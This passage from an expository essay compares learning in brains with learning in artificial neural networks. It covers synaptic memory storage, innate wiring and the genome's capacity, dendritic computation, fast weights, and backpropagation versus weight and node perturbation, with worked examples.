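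Artificial networks weaken part of this argument. A language model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, and the model can produce facts and figures from them, although nobody designed the way the weights encode them. But such a network doesn't keep a running total in its weights. The transformer that learned to follow assignments such as "x is 4" held the current values in its activity while its weights stayed fixed, and an ant's running total could also be a pattern of activity. A location that an animal notes once and uses days later is harder to explain as activity, because long-term memories can survive a halt in brain activity, as they do in people whose surgeons cool the body and stop the circulation during an operation. Synapses can change quickly enough to record a single event, but there is no account of how a few changed strengths could represent "50 metres" in a form that the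 ant's navigation can use.

Gallistel's other complaint is that synapses don't last. Most of their proteins have a half-life of two to five days, according to Abraham and colleagues. Even with a five-day half-life, less than 2% of the original molecules would remain after a month. Dendritic spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit, also appear and disappear. In the hippocampus they last one to two weeks on average. Estimates of spine replacement in the cortex range from 4% in a month to 40% in eight days.

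A structure can outlast its molecules if the cell keeps replacing them, so their loss doesn't rule out storage in connections. The loss of whole spines is a more serious objection, but a network can produce the same output with many different sets of connection strengths, and it may have to adjust old ones to learn something new without losing what it had already learned. Surviving spines also appear to matter, since in mice that learned a motor task, retention of the skill correlated strongly with how many of the new spines survived.

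### A single cell that learns a time interval

The most persuasive experiment on Gallistel's side concerns blinking. If a signal regularly comes a fraction of a second before a threat to the eye, an animal learns to blink at about the moment the threat is due. Purkinje cells, very large neurons in the cerebellum, control the timing. They normally fire 40 to 80 times a second, inhibiting the cells they connect to, and a pause in their firing allows the blink. Each receives input from around 200,000 thin parallel fibres and a single climbing fibre.

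In *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014), Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues bypassed most of this circuit in ferrets whose forebrains had been disconnected. They directly stimulated the parallel fibres as the signal and the climbing fibre as the threat. The signal was a steady train of pulses with nothing in it to mark the time, yet the Purkinje cell learned to pause at the right moment. The pause remained when drugs blocked the neighbouring inhibitory cells, so those cells weren't producing the timing.

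Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*, re-analysed recordings of such pauses trial by trial, for training intervals between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds. The pause is a single long gap between spikes, and both its start and its end scale with the training interval. One volley of input spikes is enough to trigger it, and later volleys do not change its timing.

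A weight can't do this because nothing in it specifies a delay. It multiplies whatever arrives, so halving it halves the effect of every pulse in a steady train. *The Coding Question* (2017), also by Gallistel, concludes that this memory, at least, does not consist of altered synaptic strengths.

The memory could still be at synapses. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) models how the chemistry of individual Purkinje cell synapses might record the interval. If the model is right, the synapse stores a duration as well as a strength, and Hinton's "That's all there is" is still wrong about this cell. This affects his wider case only a little, because gradient descent needs only a quantity that can change by small amounts, and a delay would work as well as a weight.

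### How far the evidence favours synapses

Abraham and colleagues describe an experiment on the sea snail *Aplysia* as the strongest challenge to synaptic storage. David Glanzman, one of the three reviewers, also worked on the experiment. After shocks to its tail, a snail withdraws its siphon for longer when touched, an effect called sensitisation. The experimenters extracted RNA (a molecule cells make from their DNA) from the nervous systems of shocked snails and injected it into untrained ones. A day later, these snails also withdrew their siphons for longer, but snails given RNA from unshocked donors did not. A drug that prevents cells from attaching certain chemical tags to their DNA blocked the effect.

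Sensitisation is an unusually simple memory, though, because the snail becomes jumpier in general and doesn't learn that one thing predicts another. The RNA made isolated sensory neurons more excitable, which may be enough to explain the behaviour, and its average effect on synaptic strength was not statistically significant. Greater excitability resembles a change in an artificial unit's bias. Biases can store much less information than weights, because a fully connected network of 1,000 units has only 1,000 biases but a million weights.

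A memory that involves particular synapses is much harder to store in the cell's nucleus, because the nucleus would need a record of which of the cell's thousands of synapses had changed. According to the review, there is no ready explanation of how it could keep one. The review suggests that simple reflexes may rely on changes to whole cells, while more complex learning needs changes at particular synapses. This fits the experiments better than attributing all learning to either kind of change.

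Defenders of the synaptic view have also broadened it to include other processes. Langille and Brown (2018), in *The Synaptic Theory of Memory*, answered six criticisms of the view by presenting synaptic plasticity as the first step in a chain of cellular and biochemical events. Finding memory-related molecules inside a cell is consistent with that account. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (2026) likewise describes a modern synaptic model that includes more than the plasticity of existing connections.

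Some of the newer evidence on wiring comes from the dentate gyrus of adult mice, which keeps producing neurons that join existing circuits. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, Ko and colleagues found that the resulting reorganisation makes precise memories vaguer. Memories stayed precise when they prevented new neurons from forming, and lost detail sooner when they encouraged new neurons to form. If the detail were stored inside individual cells, rewiring the circuit should not make memories vaguer, unless the rewiring only interfered with retrieval.

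In a 2016 collection of essays, *What is memory?*, Mu-ming Poo and others declared "a clear consensus" that specific groups of synapses store the engram. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) checked this by surveying 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. But they disagreed about what someone would have to measure to read a memory from a brain, and only 46% thought that a complete static snapshot of a brain, down to its molecules, would in principle reveal a specific memory. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists contacted responded, so these percentages are rough. They suggest that a solid majority of neuroscientists, but far from all, accept Hinton's third premise.

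### What animals can do at birth

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour is innate rather than learned during the animal's lifetime. Spiders, for example, hatch ready to hunt, and mice defend themselves against a looming shape overhead, which might be a bird of prey. Closely related species of deer mouse dig burrows of different lengths and layouts, and pups raised by a mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

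Natural selection explains why animals are born with many of their abilities. Zador compares two imaginary species that reach the same adult level of performance. Members of one are born at 98% of that level, while members of the other are born at 50% and need a month of learning to catch up. The first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive the month and they can breed sooner. Learning is an advantage when the world changes too fast for genes to keep up. A fruit-eater can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

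In many cases an animal inherits a framework and fills it in by learning. Rats have place cells in the hippocampus, which each fire when the animal is in a certain spot. These cells form a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, though the rat must learn each map. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, but they have to learn to recognize individual faces.

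Zador's evidence is strongest for insects and other short-lived animals. He concedes that humans are an outlier and may spend longer learning than any other species. Hinton's premise was about people, and it holds up better for them than it would for spiders. But people don't start from nothing either, since infants can tell faces apart soon after birth.

### The genomic bottleneck

If evolution supplies so much structure, the genome has to encode it, and the genome can't store much information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it holds 2 bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.

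Zador assumes 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. To list a synapse, the genome would have to name the neuron at the other end, and picking one out of 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The full list would be:

10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, which Zador rounds up to six orders of magnitude. With ten thousand synapses per neuron and the newer range of 61 to 99 billion neurons, the ratio rises to between 3.6 million and 6 million. Both estimates understate the gap, because they leave out synaptic strengths and assume that the entire genome encodes the brain's wiring.

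The same calculation gives a very different result for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Naming a target neuron takes 9 bits, so listing every connection takes 63,000 bits, or about 8 kilobytes. A genome can easily hold that much, and the wiring varies little between worms of an inbred strain.

For a large brain, the genome has to encode wiring rules instead of a list of connections. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire up a grid of any size. Such a grid would be useless as a brain, but the cortex does seem to repeat similar circuits many times, and visual and auditory cortex are wired much alike. A compact set of rules would be expected to produce this kind of repetition.

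The calculation shows that the genome can't specify every connection in a human brain. It doesn't measure how much of human ability is innate, because a short rule can produce a great deal of useful structure, so both sides can use it. The details that the rules leave open must come from experience or chance, as Hinton would expect, but the rules themselves may be enough to enable a newborn foal to stand.

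### Random weights and evolution

Hinton was already used to the objection that a large network needs a lot of built-in knowledge when Thompson interviewed him, three months before Zador's paper appeared. According to VoiceTube's captions, he replied, "We know now that's wrong. You can just put in random parameters and learn ..."

Hinton was right about machines, and that is clearer now than it was then. Zador wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, which is no longer true. But the success of machines doesn't show that animals learn from a random start, and a foal doesn't have enough time to learn that way.

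A network with random weights also has structure, because engineers choose its layout, objective and learning rule before training. Convolutional networks have a little knowledge of images built in, as Hinton admitted. Their design was partly inspired by the visual system, and Zador sees it as the sort of constraint that evolution would discover. Hinton wasn't really defending a blank slate either. Earlier in the interview, he said that people are very good at controlling their movements and that "our brains are clearly designed for that".

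The designer in that sentence is evolution, which Zador treats as a learning process. He describes an inner loop, in which an animal learns during its life, and an outer loop, in which natural selection favours the genomes of animals that leave more offspring over many generations. Training an artificial network from random weights has to accomplish what both loops do, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning".

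If evolution counts as learning, Hinton can keep his premise that intelligent devices are either programmed or have learned, since nobody programmed the foal. But his next step, from "we had to learn" to the learning of connection strengths, then fails for innate abilities, because evolution doesn't adjust an individual's synapses. It changes genes, which hold wiring rules, and works by selecting among variants rather than by calculating a gradient. The step is still reasonable for whatever the foal learns after it stands up.

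A newborn brain is therefore less like a network with random weights than like one that has been trained on one task and is about to be trained on another. The comparison is imperfect because engineers usually copy all or most of the old weights, whereas a parent can pass on only what fits in the genome. If the brain does follow a gradient, it starts from wiring that already works, which makes its task easier than learning from random weights, as some artificial networks have done.

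## How closely units and layers match the brain's cells and circuits

Brain cells are far more complicated than the units of an artificial network. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (April 2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls McCulloch and Pitts's model of brain cells "complete rubbish", the computational neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio calls units "caricatures of biological neurons", and the neurobiologist Mac Shine says that no two neurons look alike.

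Hinton would probably agree that a unit is a "caricature" of a neuron. At Google I/O he described a unit in a few sentences and then said, "That's about it." But a caricature can keep the features that matter, so a difference between units and neurons counts against a shared principle only if it stops connection strengths, or gradients, from doing the same job in both.

### Spikes instead of numbers

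A unit can send any number, such as 0.3, whereas a neuron sends spikes that are all about the same size. The usual way to reconcile the two is to treat the unit's output as a firing rate. Some neurons do signal by firing rate. Quanta describes a maggot cell, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that fires faster the more the maggot's body stretches.

A receiving cell needs time to read a firing rate, however. In a tenth of a second, a neuron firing 50 times a second produces five spikes and one firing 60 times a second produces six, so the cell needs about that long to tell them apart. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, estimated that one neuron can send another only a few bits during a quick judgement. They concluded that the important information must be in the connections, hence the name "connectionist". A group of similar neurons can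 convey a rate much faster than one neuron, so a unit may correspond better to a group than to a single cell.

Hinton says that nobody really knows why neurons spike. In his interview with Clark (2017), *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, he mentioned one theory that spikes are useful as noise and another that the timing of a spike encodes a number. Timing does matter in hearing, where the brain works out the direction of a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear. An artificial unit whose output stands for a firing rate loses the timing of individual spikes.

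Spikes are a bigger problem for the middle version of the shared principle than for the weak one. Strengthening a synapse slightly usually makes no difference to whether the neuron fires, until at some point it adds a whole spike. The threshold function has the same problem, since its slope is zero everywhere except at the step, which leaves gradient descent with no slope to follow. But if the neuron's other inputs vary from moment to moment, a slightly stronger synapse makes a spike slightly more likely, so the neuron's average response does have a slope.

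Spiking by itself also adds little complexity. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard simplified model that adds up its inputs, lets the total decay over time and spikes when it reaches a threshold. They trained a single artificial unit to predict the model's spikes to the millisecond. The unit received the last 80 milliseconds of activity at 100 synapses, with a separate weight for each synapse at each millisecond, or 8,000 weights in all. Its predictions were almost perfect. Training gave positive weights to the 80 excitatory inputs and negative weights to the 20 inhibitory ones, although the inputs were not labeled by type.

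### Dendrites that do their own processing

The integrate-and-fire neuron has no dendrites. Dendrites carry signals to the cell body and can also produce their own spikes, though neuroscientists long thought of them as passive cables. In *Cortical Computing*, Olena reports on recordings from mouse visual cortex in which visual stimuli set off dendritic spikes that increased the neuron's output.

In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel found that a single unit was too simple to predict the firing rate of a simulated pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency* (2023), they needed a two-layer network, with one layer representing the dendrites and the other representing the threshold at the cell body.

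Beniaguev and colleagues tested networks on a harder task, predicting individual spikes. They fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex and trained networks of different sizes to copy its output. The score in the table is the chance that a network gives a higher spike prediction to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. Guessing would score 0.5.

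| Simulated neuron | Network that copied it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1 unit | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 neuron without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Complete layer 5 neuron | 7 hidden layers of 128 units | 0.991 |

Most of the extra depth comes from NMDA receptors, channels that let current in only when neurotransmitter arrives and the voltage around them is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on whether its neighbours are active. In a separate simulation of one dendritic branch with nine synapses, the effect on the cell body also depended on whether the synapses were activated from the tip inwards or outwards towards the tip. A weighted sum of the inputs would be the same in either order. A network with four hidden units reproduced the branch's behaviour well, and one of those units responded mainly to inputs that moved inwards.

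Quanta overstates the evidence when it says that a deep network "requires" between five and eight layers to match one neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues call their result an upper bound, because a smaller network might do as well. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the score had nearly levelled off at four layers. The networks were also copying a computer model of a neuron that received random inputs. A living neuron may use only some of the model's abilities, and ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a note from the Hebrew University's brain research centre, leaves open which ones the brain uses.

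### Exclusive-or in a human dendrite

The function that needed two hidden units earlier is called exclusive-or. It is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The proof that a single unit can't compute it relies on the assumption that a larger sum never turns the unit off. But f could instead rise and then fall, so that it is 0 for a sum of 0, 1 for a sum of 1, and 0 again for a sum of 2. One unit with both weights set to 1 would then compute exclusive-or without hidden units.

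Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, studied living human tissue kept outside the body. They found that the dendrites of pyramidal neurons from the upper layers of the cortex produced calcium spikes that were largest when the input only just reached the threshold and smaller when the input was stronger. An input that sets off a spike on its own can therefore fail to do so when a second input arrives with it.

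The recordings established the unusual spikes. Li, Sun and Zang (2026) point out in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* that the exclusive-or came from a computer model based on those recordings. They simulated human neurons of three different shapes, with two groups of synapses on each. The neuron fired when either group was active alone. When both were active, the voltage in the dendrite stayed so high that the dendrite could no longer produce separate spikes, and the cell body stopped firing too. The simulated neurons computed exclusive-or whether the synapses were clustered or spread out, but only if the inputs arrived at scattered times rather than all at once.

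The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) assigns exclusive-or to the upper dendrite and ordinary "or" to the cell body, so the neuron as a whole need not output exclusive-or. Matthew Larkum, who worked on the 2020 experiments, cautioned in a news item from ECN Berlin that almost nothing is known about these dendrites in other species, and that researchers still lack information on how they work when the whole brain is active.

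### What changes if one neuron equals a small network

Seven layers of 128 units contain 896 units in total. If every human neuron were as complicated as the simulated rat cell, matching the brain's 61 to 99 billion neurons would take 55 to 89 trillion units. The true figure must be lower because many neurons have much simpler dendrites, but one unit per neuron is clearly too few.

Beniaguev and colleagues point out that in their picture only the input layer, which represents the synapses, can change with experience. The later layers are fixed because they describe how this kind of cell responds. So although their seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable numbers, an animal would have to learn only the strengths of each neuron's synapses.

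The fixed part also doesn't prevent learning by gradient. A programmer can freeze the later layers of a network and train only the first, and every weight in the first layer still has its own entry in the gradient. For a simple unit, that entry depends on the input, the error and the slope of f. It is harder to work out for a neuron with active dendrites because it also depends on the neighbouring synapses. Strengthening a synapse may have a large effect while its neighbours are active and almost none while they are quiet. A learning rule would need some information about the neighbours' activity, which the voltage in the dendrite could provide.

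Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, showed that a simple learning rule can work even in a complicated cell. They trained the synapses of a detailed model of a layer 5 neuron with active dendrites, using the perceptron rule, an early method that adjusts a single unit's weights whenever its answer is wrong. The model neuron learned to sort sets of 100, 1,000 or 2,000 patterns into two classes.

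The brain's more complicated cells may not give it abilities that simple units lack. In *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) argue that if a neuron is equivalent to a deep network, then a deep network of simple units can do what the neuron does, and nobody has shown that dendrites are necessary for those computations. They think dendrites are instead necessary for learning, because a neuron with separate compartments can keep a teaching signal apart from its ordinary activity. On that view, a simple unit models a neuron's computation reasonably well but its learning poorly.

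### Excitation, inhibition and slow chemicals

A unit can have a positive weight to one neighbour and a negative weight to another, and training can change a weight's sign. Most neurons, by contrast, either excite all the cells they connect to or inhibit all of them. An excitatory neuron can still quieten a particular target by exciting an inhibitory neuron that connects to that target, but this requires an extra cell and adds a short delay.

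It also complicates learning. Suppose that following the gradient would take a connection from 0.1 to −0.1. In an artificial network, the weight passes through zero, but an excitatory synapse can only weaken until it has no effect, and then the inhibitory route has to get stronger. The brain can still reach the same result, but it needs two changes instead of one.

Neuromodulators are harder to match to part of an artificial network. These chemicals spread more widely than ordinary neurotransmitters and act more slowly, changing how whole regions behave for seconds or minutes. "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network," Shine told Quanta. Von Hünerbein and colleagues do describe one idea from theorists, that a neuromodulator signaling reward or novelty can serve as a third factor in Hebb's rule.

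change in weight = small constant × input activity × output activity × modulator

When the modulator is at zero, the connection between the two cells doesn't change, however active they are. This covers only one function of neuromodulators, and a signal that is the same for every cell can't indicate whether an individual synapse helped.

The case in Quanta works better as a warning against treating a network diagram as a diagram of a brain than as an argument against a shared principle, because some of the researchers quoted there are adding the missing features to ordinary networks. In preliminary work, Srikanth Ramaswamy's group found that giving units different firing rates improved learning. The group has also proposed that signals that act like neuromodulators would help networks keep learning new things. If such additions work, the units were missing something useful, but the improved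 networks still learn by changing their weights.

### Hinton's fast weights

One brain feature that Hinton says artificial networks lack is variety in how fast synapses change. A typical artificial network has two time scales. Its activity changes with every input, while its weights change slowly during training and then usually stay fixed. Hinton told Clark that real synapses adapt on many time scales, and that he expected the intermediate ones to be very important for short-term memory.

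Hinton's example was a sentence with another clause inside it. A recurrent network, in which activity at one step feeds into the next, reads a sentence word by word and has to hold everything it has read so far in the activity of its hidden units, so those units are not free to process the inner clause. A computer would copy the unfinished work to another part of its memory. Hinton doubts that brains copy patterns of activity like this. He thinks they rapidly change synaptic strengths so that the pattern can be recreated when needed.

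This was how his 1973 network remembered an unfinished letter while it drew another. More than forty years later, he and Jimmy Ba, with colleagues at DeepMind, got the idea to work in a network that learned everything for itself. A simple version gives each connection a temporary fast weight on top of its ordinary one, with a rule such as:

new fast weight = 0.9 × old fast weight + 0.5 × input activity × output activity

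Suppose three units have activities of 1, 0 and 1. The rule sets fast weights of 0.5 between the first and third units and from each of them to itself, and leaves the rest at zero. If only the first unit is active at the next step, the fast weights send 0.5 to both the first and the third, producing a weaker copy of the whole pattern. The fast weights lose about half their strength after seven steps without renewal.

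Fast weights might also explain how neurons could perform attention, an operation that transformers rely on and that looks especially unlike a brain. Attention multiplies one set of activities by another. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* calls this awkward to do with neurons, because a network normally multiplies activities by weights. With fast weights, the first set of activities can become temporary weights, which then multiply the second set. It is unknown whether brains do anything like this, but short-term memory held in fast weights would extend Hinton's premise about connection strengths rather than contradict it.

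### Connections that run both ways

At Google I/O, Hinton complained that most computer vision systems were feed-forward, meaning that signals pass from the pixels to the answer and never back. He thought this helped explain why tiny changes to an image can fool them. According to VoiceTube's captions, he said that altering a few pixels in a picture of a panda can make a network confidently label it an ostrich, although it still looks exactly like a panda to a person.

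The network had been trained only to produce the right label. Hinton wanted its upper layers to reconstruct the image as well. If they mistook a panda for an ostrich, the reconstruction would not match the picture, and the mismatch would reveal the mistake. He said that Nick Frosst, a colleague in Toronto, was finding that reconstruction made networks harder to fool, and he thought top-down signals were crucial to human vision for the same reason.

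Hinton was also developing capsule networks, in which each capsule is a group of units that represents one part of an object along with its position and orientation. The capsules for an eye and a mouth each predict where the whole face should be, and the network recognises a face only if the predictions agree. Capsules have not become a standard design, and other networks have become very good at vision without them. This counts against Hinton's view of what machines need, but it doesn't show how people see.

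One-way layers leave out the backward pathways between areas of the cortex, which don't necessarily return to the same cells that sent the signal. Artificial networks can also have two-way connections, and Feldman and colleagues built one that did in the 1980s. Its 26 units and 138 links interpreted the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two positions. Units for the corners and lines supported the unit for whichever whole cube they fitted, and that unit supported them in return. Incompatible units inhibited one another, so the network settled on one complete interpretation.

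A network with loops can be redrawn without them. Running it for ten steps gives the same result as passing a signal once through ten layers that all have the same weights. With enough layers, a one-way network can therefore do what a loop does for a limited number of steps.

### Ten layers in a tenth of a second

Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's and a co-founder of OpenAI, argued at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 that if artificial units and biological neurons are similar enough, a large network with ten layers should be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. He had explained the arithmetic on a podcast in 2020, saying that neurons are so slow that they fire only about ten times in that period, which is "kind of like 10 layers" (Swell AI, *Transcript for #94*).

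Feldman and colleagues had used the same calculation in 1987 and called it the hundred-step rule. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second, and a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond. Taking "a few" as five:

500 milliseconds ÷ 5 milliseconds per step = 100 steps

100 milliseconds ÷ 10 milliseconds per step = 10 steps

The second line is Sutskever's version. The figure of ten steps is approximate, since Feldman's faster neurons would allow 20 in a tenth of a second. The figure depends on how quickly a neuron passes on a signal, not how often it fires, because each neuron in a chain of ten has to fire only once.

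Feldman and colleagues used the rule to rule out theories of the brain. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks, so the brain had to work differently, with many cells working at once. Sutskever used the same limit to make a prediction about machines. If a brain recognises an object in ten steps, replacing each neuron with a unit and each step with a layer would give a ten-layer network that recognises it too. Suitable weights must therefore exist, and training might find them.

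*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this argument treats a unit as the computational equivalent of a neuron, and calls such theorising "incredibly simplistic and fanciful". The assumption is false as it stands, but the work on dendrites suggests how many more layers would be needed to correct it. If each neuron needs seven layers, ten steps become 70 layers, or 40 if four layers per neuron are enough. Engineers already train networks with hundreds of layers. The layers would also have to carry the recent timing of each input, since the networks that imitated neurons depended on that information.

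Sutskever's argument is less helpful about the size of each layer, because "large" could mean anything up to the size of the brain, which by the earlier estimate might be tens of trillions of units. Size was a serious constraint for Feldman and colleagues too. More than a million cells in each eye send signals to the brain, so a design with a separate unit for every pair of them would need about a trillion units, ten times the number of neurons they assumed for the whole brain.

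A person who glances at a picture for a tenth of a second also brings expectations, a memory of the last few seconds and perhaps some temporary changes in synaptic strength, and a network would have to receive all of these as input. The person relies on years of learning and on wiring that evolved, too. The argument implies that good weights exist, but it doesn't show that gradient descent can find them or how many examples that would take. Sutskever became confident that such weights could be found because of an experiment in 2010. He recalls thinking "this is it" when James Martens trained a ten-layer network from start to finish without first training its layers separately.

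Even if a ten-layer network could recognise everything a person can recognise at a glance, we would learn more about machines than about brains. The network might use a different procedure from the brain's, with weights that no brain would learn.

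## Why a deep network needs to know how each connection affects the error

When a person misreads a word, billions of synapses may have contributed to the mistake. Some should strengthen, some should weaken, and most should probably stay as they are. Working out which synapses should change, and how, is the problem of credit assignment. It is harder in a deep network because most connections affect the result only through other connections. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues point out in *Backpropagation and the brain* that it is also hard to determine how changing any one synapse in the cortex would affect behaviour, because cortical synapses sit inside multilayered networks too.

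### Backpropagation with two weights

The smallest network with this problem is a chain of two linear units, each of which multiplies its input by a weight and outputs the result. Suppose the input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second weight is 2. The first unit outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 1. If the target is 2, the error is ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5.

Backpropagation starts at the output and works towards the input:

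| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the error for the output | output − target = 1 − 2 | −1 |
| Gradient for the second weight | −1 × the first unit's output (0.5) | −0.5 |
| Slope of the error for the first unit's output | −1 × the second weight (2) | −2 |
| Gradient for the first weight | −2 × the input (1) | −2 |

Both gradients are negative, so both weights should rise. Subtracting 0.1 times each gradient from its weight raises the first weight to 0.7 and the second to 2.05. The output rises to 1.435, and the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.16.

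The gradient for the first weight depends on the second weight. If the second weight were −2, the output would be −1 and the gradient for the first weight would be +6, so the first weight should fall instead of rising. The first connection's input would still be 1 and its unit would still output 0.5, so the information about which way to change the weight has to come from further along the chain.

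In a larger network, a unit usually feeds many units in the next layer. Backpropagation adds up the unit's effects through all of them and multiplies the total by the slope of the unit's function f. It uses each layer's results to compute those of the layer before it, so one backward pass produces the whole gradient. This takes little time. Allaire, Ghazvini Nejad and colleagues, in *Zeroth Order Optimization for Pretraining Language Models*, timed it on a language model with 20 million weights. A training step with backpropagation took 0.66 seconds, while a step that only ran the model forwards twice took 0.43 seconds. Computing all 20 million gradient entries took about as long as three forward runs.

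*Précis of Deep linear neural networks* (2019) uses deep chains of linear units to study how a brain might divide changes among the many layers of the cortex. Earlier theories had mostly considered how the brain spreads changes within a single area.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made backpropagation famous in 1986, but Seppo Linnainmaa and Paul Werbos had derived it independently in the 1970s, according to *Backprop*, an online history of the 1986 paper. Rumelhart and colleagues also cite a 1985 paper by Yann LeCun. Hinton told Martin Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* that press reports crediting him with the invention were "completely wrong". He said that Rumelhart was the one in their group who had the idea, in 1981. Hinton then left to work on a different learning algorithm, the Boltzmann machine, and returned to backpropagation in 1984 when he found it worked much better. He sees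 his main contribution as showing that backpropagation could learn distributed representations, as it did with the family trees.

### Measuring the effect of a change

Hinton explained backpropagation to Ford by contrasting it with a "dumb mutation algorithm", which changes one weight slightly, keeps the change if the network does better on some examples, and then moves on to the next weight. In the two-unit chain, raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the output to 1.02 and lowers the error to 0.4802. Dividing the change in error by the change in weight gives −0.0198 ÷ 0.01 = −1.98, close to the exact gradient of −2.

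This method works for any network, without any knowledge of what happens inside it. But it takes a separate trial for every weight, which is why Hinton told Ford that backpropagation would be a billion times faster in a network with a billion weights.

A brain would run out of time. In the slides for a talk, *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, Hinton gives round figures of 10¹⁴ synapses and a life of 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. At one trial a second:

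10⁹ trials ÷ 10¹⁴ synapses = 1 trial for every 100,000 synapses

So a lifetime would allow one test each for only one synapse in 100,000. Ten trials a second would raise that to one in 10,000.

Hinton told Ford that evolution has to measure the effect of a change by trying it, because a gene's success depends on an outside world that nobody can predict. In an artificial network, everything between the weights and the output is inside the system, so a computer with access to all the weights can calculate the effect of a change without trying it. A synapse doesn't have access to the strengths of the synapses further along, so it is an open question whether a brain can calculate these effects or has to measure them.

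### Changing everything at once

One shortcut is to nudge all the weights at random in the same trial, then adjust each weight based on its own nudge and the change in the error. If both weights in the chain go up by 0.01, the error falls by about 0.025, so the estimated gradient is −2.5 for each weight. If the first goes up by 0.01 and the second goes down by 0.01, the error falls by about 0.015, so the estimates are −1.5 for the first weight and +1.5 for the second. Neither trial gives the true gradient, and the +1.5 has the wrong sign. But averaging the two estimates for each weight gives −2 and −0.5, which is the true gradient.

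Weight perturbation, as this method is called, therefore follows the gradient on average. But the estimate for each weight also includes the effects of nudging every other weight. With two weights, two trials are enough to cancel out these extra effects, but larger networks need many more trials.

Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, calculated how much slower learning is when a network estimates the gradient by adding random noise. They studied a single layer of linear units with N inputs and M outputs, and so M × N weights, and gave each method its best learning rate. Weight perturbation, which adds noise to each weight, was slower than true gradient descent by a factor of M × N. Node perturbation, which adds noise to each output unit instead, was slower by a factor of only M. It changes each connection according to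 its unit's noise, its own input and the change in the error. In their simulated network of 20 inputs and 25 outputs, node perturbation would be about 25 times slower than gradient descent, and weight perturbation about 500 times slower.

A single weight-perturbation update contains noise roughly √(MN) times as large as the useful part. Averaging reduces the noise only by the square root of the number of trials, so it takes about MN trials to bring the noise down to the size of the useful part. Nudging every weight at once therefore scales no better than nudging them one by one. The 2005 journal version adds that the network learns faster with simultaneous nudges, but by a factor that doesn't depend on its size.

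When Werfel and colleagues made the learning rate very small, all three methods produced identical learning curves. At that rate, most of each noisy update barely affects the error, and the useful part adds up over many updates. Gradient descent matched the other two methods only because it was held to the same small steps, and it could have finished far sooner with much larger ones.

Node perturbation looks like the more promising method for a brain. Neurons already fluctuate at random, and a neuromodulator could broadcast a single signal of whether things went better or worse than expected. A synapse would need only that signal, its own input and some record of its neuron's recent fluctuation. But *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025) confirms that the number of trials still grows with the number of units. At one trial per second, running one trial for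 each of 61 to 99 billion neurons would take 61 to 99 lifetimes, using Hinton's figure of 10⁹ seconds per lifetime.

A Hebbian rule needs no trials, but it makes the same change whatever the right answer is, as in the earlier example with a single unit.

| Method | What reaches each connection | Cost as the network grows |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Its own entry in the gradient | One forward and one backward pass |
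| One weight at a time | The result of nudging that weight alone | One trial per weight |
| Weight perturbation | One shared result, plus its own nudge | About one trial per weight |
| Node perturbation | One shared result, plus its unit's nudge | About one trial per unit |
| Hebbian learning | The activity on both sides | No trials, but no information about the error |

These results are for a difficult case in which every direction matters equally. Werfel and colleagues point out that the noisy methods do better when a problem effectively has fewer dimensions, and that node perturbation can rival gradient descent even in a very large network with few outputs. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) reports that the ranking can reverse. In work by Züge and colleagues, weight perturbation matched or beat node perturbation, depending on how long each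 trial lasted and how many dimensions the task effectively had.

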